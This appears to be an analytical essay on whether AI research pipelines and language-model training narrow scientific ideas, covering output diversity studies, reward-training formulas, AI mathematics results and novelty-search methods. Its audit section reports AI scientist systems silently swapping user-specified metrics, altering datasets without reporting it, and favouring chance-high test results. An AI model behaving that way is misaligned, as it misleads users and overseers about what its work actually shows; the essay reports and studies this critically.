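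The measures in the last two rows of the table would themselves mark down a reframing. One rewards an idea for containing next year's most common keywords, and an idea that a field takes ten years to accept won't contain them. The other gives an idea the average citation score of the 20 most similar papers already published in its area. Few papers closely resemble a reframing, so its score would come from papers it has little to do with. When Tang and Yang checked this method on human papers, its scores had a correlation of only 0.155 with the papers' actual citations. Their pooled citation score for AI ideas is also lower than the separate score for each of the five set-ups, and they don't explain why.

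Four of the five models were small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters. The fifth was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken, and it ran only 2,400 times, on papers from 2022. Its ideas matched human papers on the citation score, but their breadth was only 0.518, against 0.585 for the human papers from that year. GPT-5.4 was the strongest model in the study, and its ideas were the narrowest. One large model can't establish a trend, but this result gives no reason to expect better models to produce broader ideas.

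### Similarity between models

A pipeline could try to get more variety by using models from several companies. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 models on 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, collecting 50 answers to each request from each model. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave identical answers.

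The 0.1 to 0.2 similarity between answers to unrelated requests is a weak baseline for judging whether those similarities are high, and Jiang and colleagues call it only a reference for the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Some convergence therefore remains, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same request.

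Neither study has a human baseline. In a new sample of 750 metaphors from 15 models, Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80.5% compared time to a river. People have made this comparison since Heraclitus, so its frequency could be a fault in the models or could match what people write. The researchers tried to collect human answers, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

Bisht and colleagues ran a similar test on scientific hypotheses. They gave 12 models from four companies the full text of about 100 papers in materials science and biology, and asked for new hypotheses extending each one. For the materials papers, hypotheses from different companies' models had an average similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.72 for repeated answers from one model. They also calculated the Vendi score, an estimate of how many distinct items a set effectively contains. Ten hypotheses from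 one model scored 2.9, and ten from ten different models scored only 3.6.

The figure of 2.9 doesn't mean that a model has only three ideas. The Vendi score is

exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of pairwise similarities divided by the number of items. Suppose ten hypotheses are all different, but each pair has a similarity of 0.7, as different answers to the same request typically did in the test by Schaeffer and colleagues. One eigenvalue is then 0.73 and the other nine are 0.03 each, which gives a score of about 3.2. The comparison between one model and ten is more informative, because the same effect applies to both. Using ten models raised the effective number by about a quarter.

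Tang and Yang similarly found that even ideas from different models were closer together than human papers, with an average distance of 0.570 compared with 0.599. A second company's model is therefore unlikely to propose many ideas that the first would have missed. It is also unlikely to accept many that the first rejected, because models from different companies tend to give similar ratings.

### How rewards change what a model proposes

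The usual explanation for this narrowness is training. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then adjust it so that its outputs earn higher rewards, which may come from a model of human preferences or from an automatic check of the answer. To stop the model from changing too much, they subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. Training then aims to maximise

E[r(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

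where r(y) is the reward for output y, π₀ and π are the probabilities the model gives to outputs before and after training, KL measures how far π has moved from π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

As *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows, the best solution takes only a few lines to find. The probabilities must add up to 1, and at the maximum no small shift of probability between outputs can help. This gives

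log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β + a constant,

so each output's new probability is proportional to its base probability times exp(r(y)/β). Physicists call this form a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

Under this formula, training against a conservative scorer makes the model produce fewer reframings. Suppose a reframing gets a reward 1 point lower than a conventional idea. With β = 0.5, its odds relative to the conventional idea fall by a factor of exp(1/0.5) = e², or about 7.4. If the base model produced a reframing once in 1,000 attempts and everything else it produced earned 1 point more, the trained model would produce a reframing about once in 7,400 attempts.

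| β | Odds fall by a factor of | Attempts per reframing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2,700 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 7,400 |
| 0.25 | 55 | 55,000 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 22 million |

The factor depends on the reward gap divided by β, a setting unrelated to science, so the same modest bias in the scorer can have a small or an enormous effect. The effect compounds if developers train in rounds, using each new model as the base for the next. After three rounds with β = 0.5, the odds have fallen by a factor of about 400.

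Under the same formula, if a fair scorer gives a reframing and a conventional idea the same reward, training leaves their relative odds exactly as they were in the base model.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves, in its own setting, that under a penalty of this kind every output the base model could produce keeps some probability. It concludes that the penalty prevents collapse onto a few outputs. In theory, then, a pipeline could still find the reframing by generating more ideas. But a real model may be unable to represent the ideal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this happens when β is small, and that training then ends at a narrow distribution that earns high rewards from very few outputs. If so, the table is too optimistic for small values of β.

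### Whether people prefer typical text

The rewards themselves may favour familiar ideas. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They model the reward as

r(y) = true worth + α × log π₀(y) + noise,

where log π₀(y) is higher for text the base model finds more likely. A positive α means that people give higher ratings to typical text than to unusual text of equal worth.

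To test this, they used a dataset in which people had rated chatbot answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, people tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

This fits the definition of a conservative scorer better than most of the peer-review evidence does, because it compares answers of equal measured quality. But the measure covered only correctness, and a more typical answer may also be clearer, which is a good reason to call it more helpful. These were also ordinary chatbot answers, so the raters weren't judging the quality of scientific ideas.

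Putting this reward into the formula for the trained model gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ × exp(true worth / β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

With α = 0.57 and β = 0.5, γ is 2.14. If the base model produces an idea a hundredth as often as an equally good conventional one, that idea would then become about 19,000 times rarer than the conventional one. Its true worth would have to be about 2.6 points higher for it to keep its original odds.

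The real effect could be far smaller. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. If a 200-token proposal is a hundredth as likely as another of the same length, their average log-probabilities differ by only 0.023 per token. If α applies to that difference, the bias lowers the proposal's odds by about 3%. The evidence that the bias exists in this kind of data is good, but it doesn't establish how strongly the bias suppresses an unusual idea.

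More preference data wouldn't remove the bias, because a reward model that captured people's preferences perfectly would capture this one too, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out. The same paper found that a language model can produce either less or more variety than the human text it is meant to match, depending on the model and the data. The kind of training also seems to matter. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which training on example answers preserved variety and training on preferences reduced it. After alignment, between 40% and 79% of the questions in one test set got answers that all meant the same thing.

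None of this shows that reward training narrowed the scientific ideas in the earlier studies. Tang and Yang didn't run base models for comparison, and Jiang and colleagues leave the cause of the similarity open, listing the original training data, alignment and memorisation among the possible causes. Running a base model and its reward-trained version from the same starting papers would be a fairly inexpensive test.

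### Whether reinforcement learning narrows what a model can reach

A related dispute concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the model's answers to math or coding problems. Researchers measure results with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. It measures how reliably the model solves problems when k = 1, and which problems it can solve at all when k is large.

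Training can raise a model's average success on a single attempt while lowering its chance of solving a hard problem at least once in many attempts. In an invented example, a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and a harder one 2% of the time. After training, it solves the easier problem 90% of the time and the harder one 0.05% of the time. Its average success on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%, but its chance of solving the harder problem at least once in 200 attempts falls from 98% to about 10%.

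*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which standard training often improved success on the first attempt but did not extend the range of problems the model could solve in many attempts, and sometimes narrowed it. This happens because the model learns from its own attempts, so a problem it never solves gives it nothing to reinforce. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) describes how models can also become overconfident early in training and stop exploring. The curriculum paper argues that the limit comes from the standard method, and that training on a suitable sequence of problems can enable a model to solve problems its base model could not.

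Even if the curriculum paper is right, its result would only partly apply to reframings. Its method relies on a program that can identify correct answers, and no such program exists for a new research question. If the scorer gives reframings low scores, producing more of them in training would only give the model more chances to learn to avoid them. The dispute is more relevant to a reframing that solves an accepted, checkable problem, as the neural network in the ImageNet contest did.

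### Prompting and sampling fixes

If training has made unusual ideas rare without removing them, a different prompt might bring them back. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which asks the model for several answers at once along with the probability of each. They reason that a trained model asked for one joke gives its most likely joke, but when asked for a range of jokes, it gives something closer to the range the base model learned. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) supports part of this reasoning, as its title suggests.

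In creative writing, verbalized sampling increased measured variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking for one answer at a time, bringing it to 66.8% of the base model's level. It also raised human ratings by 25.7%. More capable models benefited more, which is encouraging for pipelines. One version of the prompt asks only for answers with a probability below 0.10, and would be the natural one to try for reframings.

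The stated probabilities may add little, though, and asking for a list may be enough. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all possible answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 92.8% of the correct ones and a verbalized version covered 87.2%. With a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

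Rewording the request also helps, but possibly less than embedding measures suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of a request for a metaphor, on 12 topics with 15 models. The most effective rewording told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and it nearly tripled the effective number of directions the answers covered in the embedding space, from 43.7 to 120.2. But when a language model labelled the idea in each answer, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The most common idea's share of the answers that could be classified fell from 48% to about 35%. So a prompt can greatly increase variety as measured by embeddings while adding few new ideas, and an instruction to be novel may do the same in a research pipeline.

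Changing how a model picks its words has increased variety less. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, a method meant to increase variety, and 61.2% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. They consider training another crucial part of the solution. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p sampling had never been shown to increase variety, so its failure isn't evidence against other fixes. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* found that simple changes to sampling and prompts didn't increase variety enough in book reviews and code, and it also points to alignment training.

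Developers could change the training objective. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward causes the narrowing, and that the penalty only limits it. Its remedy divides each reward by the probability of the outcome, so a rare success counts for more. The model then produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. A reframing with a reward of 1 would appear half as often as a conventional idea with a reward of 2, even if the base model rarely produced the reframing. This would greatly reduce the effect of a biased scorer, but the pipeline would also keep producing many ideas that deserve their low scores.

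Another approach, used by *SimpleStrat*, is to divide the possible answers into groups and sample from each. Its slides give the example of a model that chose rock in 99 of 100 games of rock paper scissors. The method covered up to five times as many valid answers on its own test. It suits questions whose answers fall into known groups, but a research pipeline would have to choose the groups from a field's existing categories, and a reframing may not fit any of them. Search methods that keep an archive of varied solutions, instead of relying on the model for variety, also need someone to decide what counts as a different kind of solution.

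## What working pipelines and AI-using scientists have produced

Scientists have used AI methods for decades, so their published papers can show whether AI use is associated with narrower research outside controlled tests. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. But taken together, AI-assisted papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other papers.

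The team trained a language model called BERT to recognise AI-assisted papers from their titles and abstracts, using papers from AI journals and conferences as examples. It picked out 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. Compared with experts' labels on 1,320 papers, BERT scored 0.875 on a measure that combines the share of its picks that were right with the share of AI papers it found. This method misses researchers who used AI without mentioning it in the abstract, for instance to suggest a hypothesis. The most common methods included support vector machines and neural networks for images, which analyse data that a person has chosen. So the study is mostly about AI as an instrument and provides little evidence about pipelines that choose their own ideas. Papers published since 2023 show the same pattern, though less clearly.

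To measure topical ground, Hao and colleagues turned each paper into a vector, drew 1,000 AI papers or 1,000 other papers at random, and found the average position c of the sample. The extent of the sample is the distance from c to the farthest paper:

extent = max ‖pᵢ − c‖.

They repeated this 1,000 times and compared the medians. This measure depends entirely on the most unusual paper in each sample, whereas Tang and Yang measured average breadth. It is therefore better at detecting an occasional outlier, but an outlier may be a badly written abstract as easily as a reframing. The AI papers were also more concentrated by a second measure, based on the whole distribution.

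A rival explanation is that the papers cluster because scientists apply AI to problems that already have plenty of data, which could happen even if AI had no effect on how anyone thinks. AI was more common in topics whose papers often mention data, and the correlation rose from 0.24 before 2015 to 0.43 in the period of large language models. Hao and colleagues sorted topics into ten tiers by this measure and still found that AI papers covered less topical ground within each tier. This weakens the rival explanation but doesn't rule it out, because AI users may still choose the data-rich problems within a topic. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Either way, a preference for existing data would work against ideas like John Snow's, which needed a column that William Farr's table didn't have.

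The career benefits also depend on who adopts AI. When Hao and colleagues compared scientists who started using AI in their third year with others who had similar early citation counts, the AI users' lead in the tenth year was only 24%. AI papers receive about twice as many citations a year as other papers but have lower disruption scores, so a reward model trained on citations would tend to favour less disruptive work. However, narrowness is a poor sign of missing reframings, because a subfield's breadth had almost no correlation with how disruptive its papers were.

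### Audits of pipelines

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined how pipelines select what to report by testing Agent Laboratory and the second version of the AI Scientist on an invented task that neither could have seen in training. The systems had to develop a method for predicting whether a hidden rule, such as one requiring exactly three triangles, would accept or reject a string of coloured shapes.

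| Possible fault | What the systems did |
|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | Tended to pick those with high earlier scores, or the first few in the list |
| Data leakage | Did not look at test data during training, but sometimes made or cut down datasets without reporting it |
| Misusing metrics | Chose somewhat arbitrarily, and sometimes replaced the metric the user had specified |
| Selecting results afterwards | Favoured experiments with strong test results, even when training or validation results were weak |

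The last fault allows chance results to be mistaken for progress. Suppose ten versions of a method are all 70% accurate and a pipeline tests each on 1,000 examples. If their errors are independent, the measured accuracies will have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points by chance, and the best of the ten will look, on average, about 2.2 points better than it is. This error lets in weak ideas of every kind, and there is no sign that it affects unconventional ideas more than others. Replacing a metric isn't evidence of reframing either, because a reframing comes with a reason for the new standard, and these systems' choices could depend on the order in which the prompt listed the metrics.

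Luo and colleagues also asked a language model to detect the faults. It was right 51% of the time when it saw only the finished paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. An automated reviewer that reads only papers will therefore often reward results that a pipeline selected because they scored well by chance.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), the study of 25,000 agent runs that Bisht and colleagues cited, examines how agents use evidence. A language model labelled each step of a run as, for example, a hypothesis, a test or a change of belief, and linked the steps that depended on one another. Agents failed to use evidence they had gathered in 82% of routine workflows, such as setting up a simulation, and in 60% of tasks that required them to identify something unknown,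 such as the ions in a solution. Some of the failures in routine workflows are probably harmless, because a routine step that goes as expected gives an agent nothing to revise. The failures in identification tasks are more worrying for how agents would handle anomalies, because the answers to those tasks depended on the evidence.

The agent framework accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the underlying model's reasoning ability, so a developer probably can't fix the problem by adding a step that tells the agent to look for anomalies. But newer models have overtaken the three tested, which were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the runs, including its own.

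*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, and a harder test. An agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer the central question of each of two unpublished papers. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new tables of data differ from earlier ones. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

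The agents' hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ones, so generating ideas wasn't the main weakness. Each agent started with its most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on small or artificial data, and abandoned its most ambitious aims within ten hours. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both agents used less than half of their budgets.

In this way, the agents selected against ambitious ideas even without a conservative scorer. If a quick test detects a real effect only 30% of the time, an agent that trusts it will discard 70% of its correct hypotheses. If the agent tests its boldest ideas first, it will lose most of them and settle on something safer. The agents also consulted automated reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human graders later did. The agents responded by adding caveats rather than returning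 to the ideas they had dropped, so a better reviewer might not have helped.

Two questions are a very small sample. The graders also had their own preferred approaches and knew that an AI system had written the papers. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. People set both questions, so the test can't show whether an agent would have proposed a better one.

### The mathematical record

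Pipelines have done much better in mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Noga Alon called it a "spectacular solution" to a problem that had been open for eight decades (Washington Post, 2026).

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes two larger efforts. In August, Anthropic reported that an employee with no mathematical training had asked a Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. The model didn't prove the hypothesis, but it raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from about 42% to more than 66%. Lean, a program that checks proofs, has verified the argument, and a later proof by a different method reached the same bounds.

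In September OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. About ten thousand agents produced the proof in 88 hours, and checking it in Lean took another 17. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem, said that it "has apparently been settled", although the version without an outside force remains open. In late September independent review was still incomplete, and reviewers had yet to confirm that the statement in Lean matched the mathematical claim. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had been extending an existing line of work towards the same result with AI assistance. The origin of OpenAI's ideas is disputed, but the result lies in an area that people were already pursuing.

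OpenAI then published 722 manuscripts on 6 October, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given a model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Mathematicians have not confirmed the most prominent claims.

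The first checks found both errors and good work. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and thought seven were relevant, but only one of those seven had a proof checked in Lean. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. It also quotes Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

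### Proof as a scorer

A proof assistant such as Lean checks that every step of a proof follows from definitions, axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. A valid proof passes even if its author is unknown, its method is strange and its conclusion contradicts what experts expect. OpenAI's model disproved an answer that Erdős had proposed, so a reviewer who scored plausibility might well have marked the new answer down.

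Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the October manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who couldn't follow the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. Clarity matters because readers can't build on an argument they don't understand. But a hurried reviewer can mistake a badly explained new idea for nonsense, whereas a proof checker can distinguish a valid argument from an invalid one.

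Proofs can be checked even when the axioms change. Around 1830, János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky published a geometry that rejected Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, and most mathematicians ignored it for about three decades. A proof checker given their axioms could have confirmed their theorems immediately. But it would also have confirmed theorems from any number of pointless axiom systems, and its results would not have shown which system was worth studying.

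A valid proof needn't be new. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers said that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing papers that the keeper of the problem list had missed. A proof that uses new concepts may also take longer to formalise, because someone first has to build those concepts from existing definitions.

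A pipeline that uses proof still needs another way to decide which theorems matter, and developers have mostly used lists of open problems. Erdős problems have become an informal benchmark for AI, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* counts 1,217 of them on the main list, 652 still unsolved. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI says it expanded its tests on research problems after its models had saturated its existing mathematics benchmarks. Scoring by a list of open problems rewards any valid answer to a question that mathematicians already ask but gives no credit for a new question, however good, so the pipeline becomes conservative in how it chooses theorems rather than in how it judges arguments.

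### Whether any result changed a field's questions

So far, none of the mathematical results has clearly changed the questions researchers in its field ask. The best-known ones answer decades-old questions. A surprising answer can still lead to new questions, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the disproof of Erdős's conjecture has already inspired further work. The first two papers to follow up the Navier-Stokes result examine what its construction depends on. A change in a field's questions usually takes years to show, so not seeing one after a few months is weak evidence that none will come.

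The model may have generated some of the October questions itself. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of certain problems, because the problems were so specific or ran against expert opinion. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this, according to Infobae. If the mathematicians are right, the model can generate research questions as well as answer them, but a very specific question inside an established field is probably still normal science.

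Mathematicians are arguing about their standards, though. More than two dozen Fields medallists signed a declaration in September calling companies' use of mathematical problems as a benchmark "detrimental to the science of mathematics". Others are asking what deserves credit when a model can produce a proof in hours. A change in what mathematicians value would resemble a Kuhnian change of standards, but the idea came from people responding to the volume of AI results, not from a pipeline.

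Gusev and Bernal Neira gave their agents much more freedom. They told swarms of coding agents to make "real, correct, useful progress" on a topic or a whole field, supplied papers and computing tools, and contributed no scientific ideas. A fresh agent reviewed each result. Within weeks, the swarms had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked. They describe much of the work as the "incremental advance" that makes up most of what a working scientist produces, which is close to Kuhn's description of normal science.

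This fits the generation claim, since nobody had restricted the agents to a list of problems. But Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that a full review would take them months, so the notes could contain a reframing that nobody has read yet, or an agent reviewer could have rejected one. They have released the unedited output, which other researchers could search for proposals that question a field's usual problems or standards.

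They argue that review has replaced production as the bottleneck. In a survey they cite, 46% of the scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the time they saved checking its output. Readers who can't keep up will probably let automated reviewers choose what they read, which would bring back the biases that proof avoids. A mathematician with time for 5% of 722 manuscripts can read 36. If a reviewer with the bias in the earlier equal-spread example picked those 36, a reframing would be about a twelfth as likely to be chosen as a conventional paper, even if every proof were valid.

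## Novelty search, quality-diversity and open-ended methods

Pipelines lose low-scoring ideas because they spend their effort on the ones that score best, but a search doesn't have to work this way. Researchers in evolutionary computation, who improve designs by randomly changing copies of earlier ones and keeping some of the results, have developed methods that also keep poor scorers or ignore the score altogether. Several recent AI systems use these methods, which can protect ideas that a plain ranking would drop. But someone usually has to specify in advance which differences between ideas count, and a reframing may differ in a way nobody listed.

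### Deception

A problem is deceptive if steps that raise the score lead away from the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. Pulling the fingers apart looks like progress but tightens the tube, so the wearer has to get free by first pushing them together, which looks like a step backwards.

Deception can occur even when the scorer is unbiased. When an agent like Autoresearch drops a design that starts badly, the score is correct, because the design is worse at that point. Reviewers who mark down unconventional work of equal worth are a different problem, and a method that overcomes deception might not reduce their bias.

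A common remedy is to train a system on a series of easier tasks that lead up to the hard one. This requires knowing the intermediate steps in advance, and nobody knows them for a reframing that hasn't happened yet.

### Rewarding novelty alone

Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, proposed dropping the objective and rewarding any solution that behaves unlike those the search has already produced. The novelty of a solution x is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours:

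ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)],

where μ₁ to μₖ are x's nearest neighbours in the current population and in an archive of behaviours that were novel when they first appeared. With k = 3, a solution whose neighbours are at distances 1, 2 and 3 scores 2, while one whose neighbours are at 20, 25 and 30 scores 25. The second score falls as the search produces more solutions like it, so the reward keeps moving to unexplored areas. The archive discourages the search from going back over old ground.

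Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on simulated robots in mazes, each steered by a small neural network. In an ordinary search, a robot's score was 300 minus its final distance from the goal. A robot stuck in a dead end 40 units from the goal would score 260, while one on the correct route but still 150 units away would score 150, so selection would favour the robot in the dead end. Novelty search also used the robot's final position, but rewarded it for stopping where no other robot had stopped.

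| Basis of selection | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Random choice | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the hard maze, rewarding progress towards the goal worked no better than selecting robots at random. Novelty search was also about three times as fast as rewarding progress in the medium maze. In a second task, a simulated two-legged robot walked further with controllers produced by novelty search than with controllers selected for the objective.

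The experimenters had made the search easier by comparing robots on their final position, which is what matters in a maze. They then varied this choice. Recording each robot's position 200 times during a run, instead of once at the end, made no significant difference. Dividing the maze into a coarse grid and ignoring differences within each square usually did no harm either. In the worst case, a grid of only 16 squares, the search was about three times slower but still far better than selecting for closeness to the goal.

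Comparing robots only by their distance from the goal hurt novelty search much more, because it treated robots in quite different parts of the maze as the same. Novelty search then solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs.

Results were even worse with two of the outer walls removed. Novelty search solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs, and selection for closeness to the goal solved it in 2 of 100. When the maze is enclosed, robots soon run out of easy places to stop and have to steer better to reach anywhere new. Without those two walls, a robot can always stop somewhere new by wandering off at a slightly different angle.

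The space of research ideas looks more like the open maze. A pipeline that rewarded novelty alone could go on forever proposing the same study for another gene or city. It could also propose gibberish, which is further from the existing literature than any reframing.

Some fields can partly constrain a novelty search. In mathematics, the search could accept only theorems whose proofs a proof assistant has verified, but it would still have endless trivial theorems to explore.

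The maze also had a known goal. Novelty search ignored it when choosing which robots to build on, but the experimenters still checked every robot against it to know when to stop the search. Nobody has an equivalent check for a reframing, so a pipeline could generate one and keep searching.

### Keeping the best of each kind

Quality-diversity methods use a score but apply it only among similar solutions. The best-known one is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe in these steps:

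1. Choose a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and some features (often called descriptors), such as its height and weight.
2. Divide the range of each feature into intervals. Every combination of intervals is a cell.
3. Generate some random solutions, put each in the cell that matches its features, and keep only the best in each cell.
4. Pick a filled cell at random and make an altered copy of its occupant.
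5. Measure the copy's performance and features. If its cell is empty or its occupant performs worse, the copy moves in and any previous occupant is discarded.
6. Repeat the last two steps until time or computing power runs out.

Mouret and Clune tried this on neural networks that had to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel retina, using wiring cost and modularity as the features. MAP-Elites found better networks than an algorithm that selected only for performance, even when they compared only the best network from each run. The ancestors of good networks often lay in distant parts of the map. Mouret and Clune call the data preliminary, but the result suggests that keeping solutions that look second-rate can be the fastest way to find an excellent one.

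Copernicus's astronomy shows how the choice of features can determine whether a reframing survives. Suppose an archive in the 1540s sorted planetary models by two features, the number of circles and the body at the centre, and the models had these invented accuracy scores.

| | Earth at the centre | Sun at the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Few circles | 0.70 | empty |
| Many circles | 0.80 | 0.78 |

An agent that kept only the most accurate model would drop the Sun-centred one. MAP-Elites keeps it because it has a cell to itself. With three cells filled, the algorithm alters the Sun-centred model in a third of its attempts. If one in 200 of those alterations replaces the circles with ellipses, the change takes about 600 attempts on average. The new model scores 0.95 and fills the empty cell.

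If the length of the calculations replaced the central body as a feature, and both models with many circles needed long calculations, they would land in the same cell. The algorithm would keep the model that scores 0.80 and discard the Sun-centred one, which scores 0.78. An astronomer who wanted better tables might well have chosen the number of circles and the length of the calculations as the two features. To choose the central body instead, the astronomer would already have had to take a Sun-centred model seriously.

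Quality-diversity can help with a scorer's bias as well as with deception, but only if its features put reframings and conventional ideas in separate cells. In the earlier equal-spread example, a strict cut kept an average of 0.4 of the 100 reframings in a batch. If all 100 had shared a cell of their own, the archive would have kept the best-scoring one, because a bias that takes a point off every idea in a cell doesn't change which one scores highest.

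Adding more features makes this more likely but spreads the search over more cells. Four features with ten intervals each give 10,000 cells. If every cell were full, each attempt would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of altering the Sun-centred model, and finding ellipses would take about two million attempts instead of 600. Six features give a million cells. In an archive of 10,000 ideas, hardly any might then share a cell, and the pipeline would keep nearly everything it produced.

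### Generating new problems

MAP-Elites looks for different solutions to one problem, while POET, which Rui Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, also generates new problems, though all of them involve crossing terrain. It pairs simulated two-legged walkers with obstacle courses, creates new courses by altering old ones, and keeps a course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It also regularly tries walkers on one another's courses. One walker that had been shuffling across flat ground on its knee learned to stand up on a course with stumps, and when it returned to the flat ground it did better than before.

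Researchers call a process open-ended if it keeps producing new and interesting things. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, turn this into a definition that depends on an observer. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting the system's item number T after seeing the first t items. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

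- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later item T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

In words, there is always something less predictable to come (novelty), and seeing more of the earlier items makes any later item easier to predict (learnability). A television showing random noise fails on novelty, because an observer who has learned the overall pattern of the noise has nothing more to learn. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated kinds of noise, it fails on learnability, because the earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

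Learnability could help to tell reframings from nonsense. Both are surprising at first, but understanding relativity makes its later consequences easier to predict, whereas reading one page of random words doesn't help predict the next. A pipeline could use this test only after developing an idea through several follow-ups, so the test can't help with ideas that the pipeline rejects immediately.

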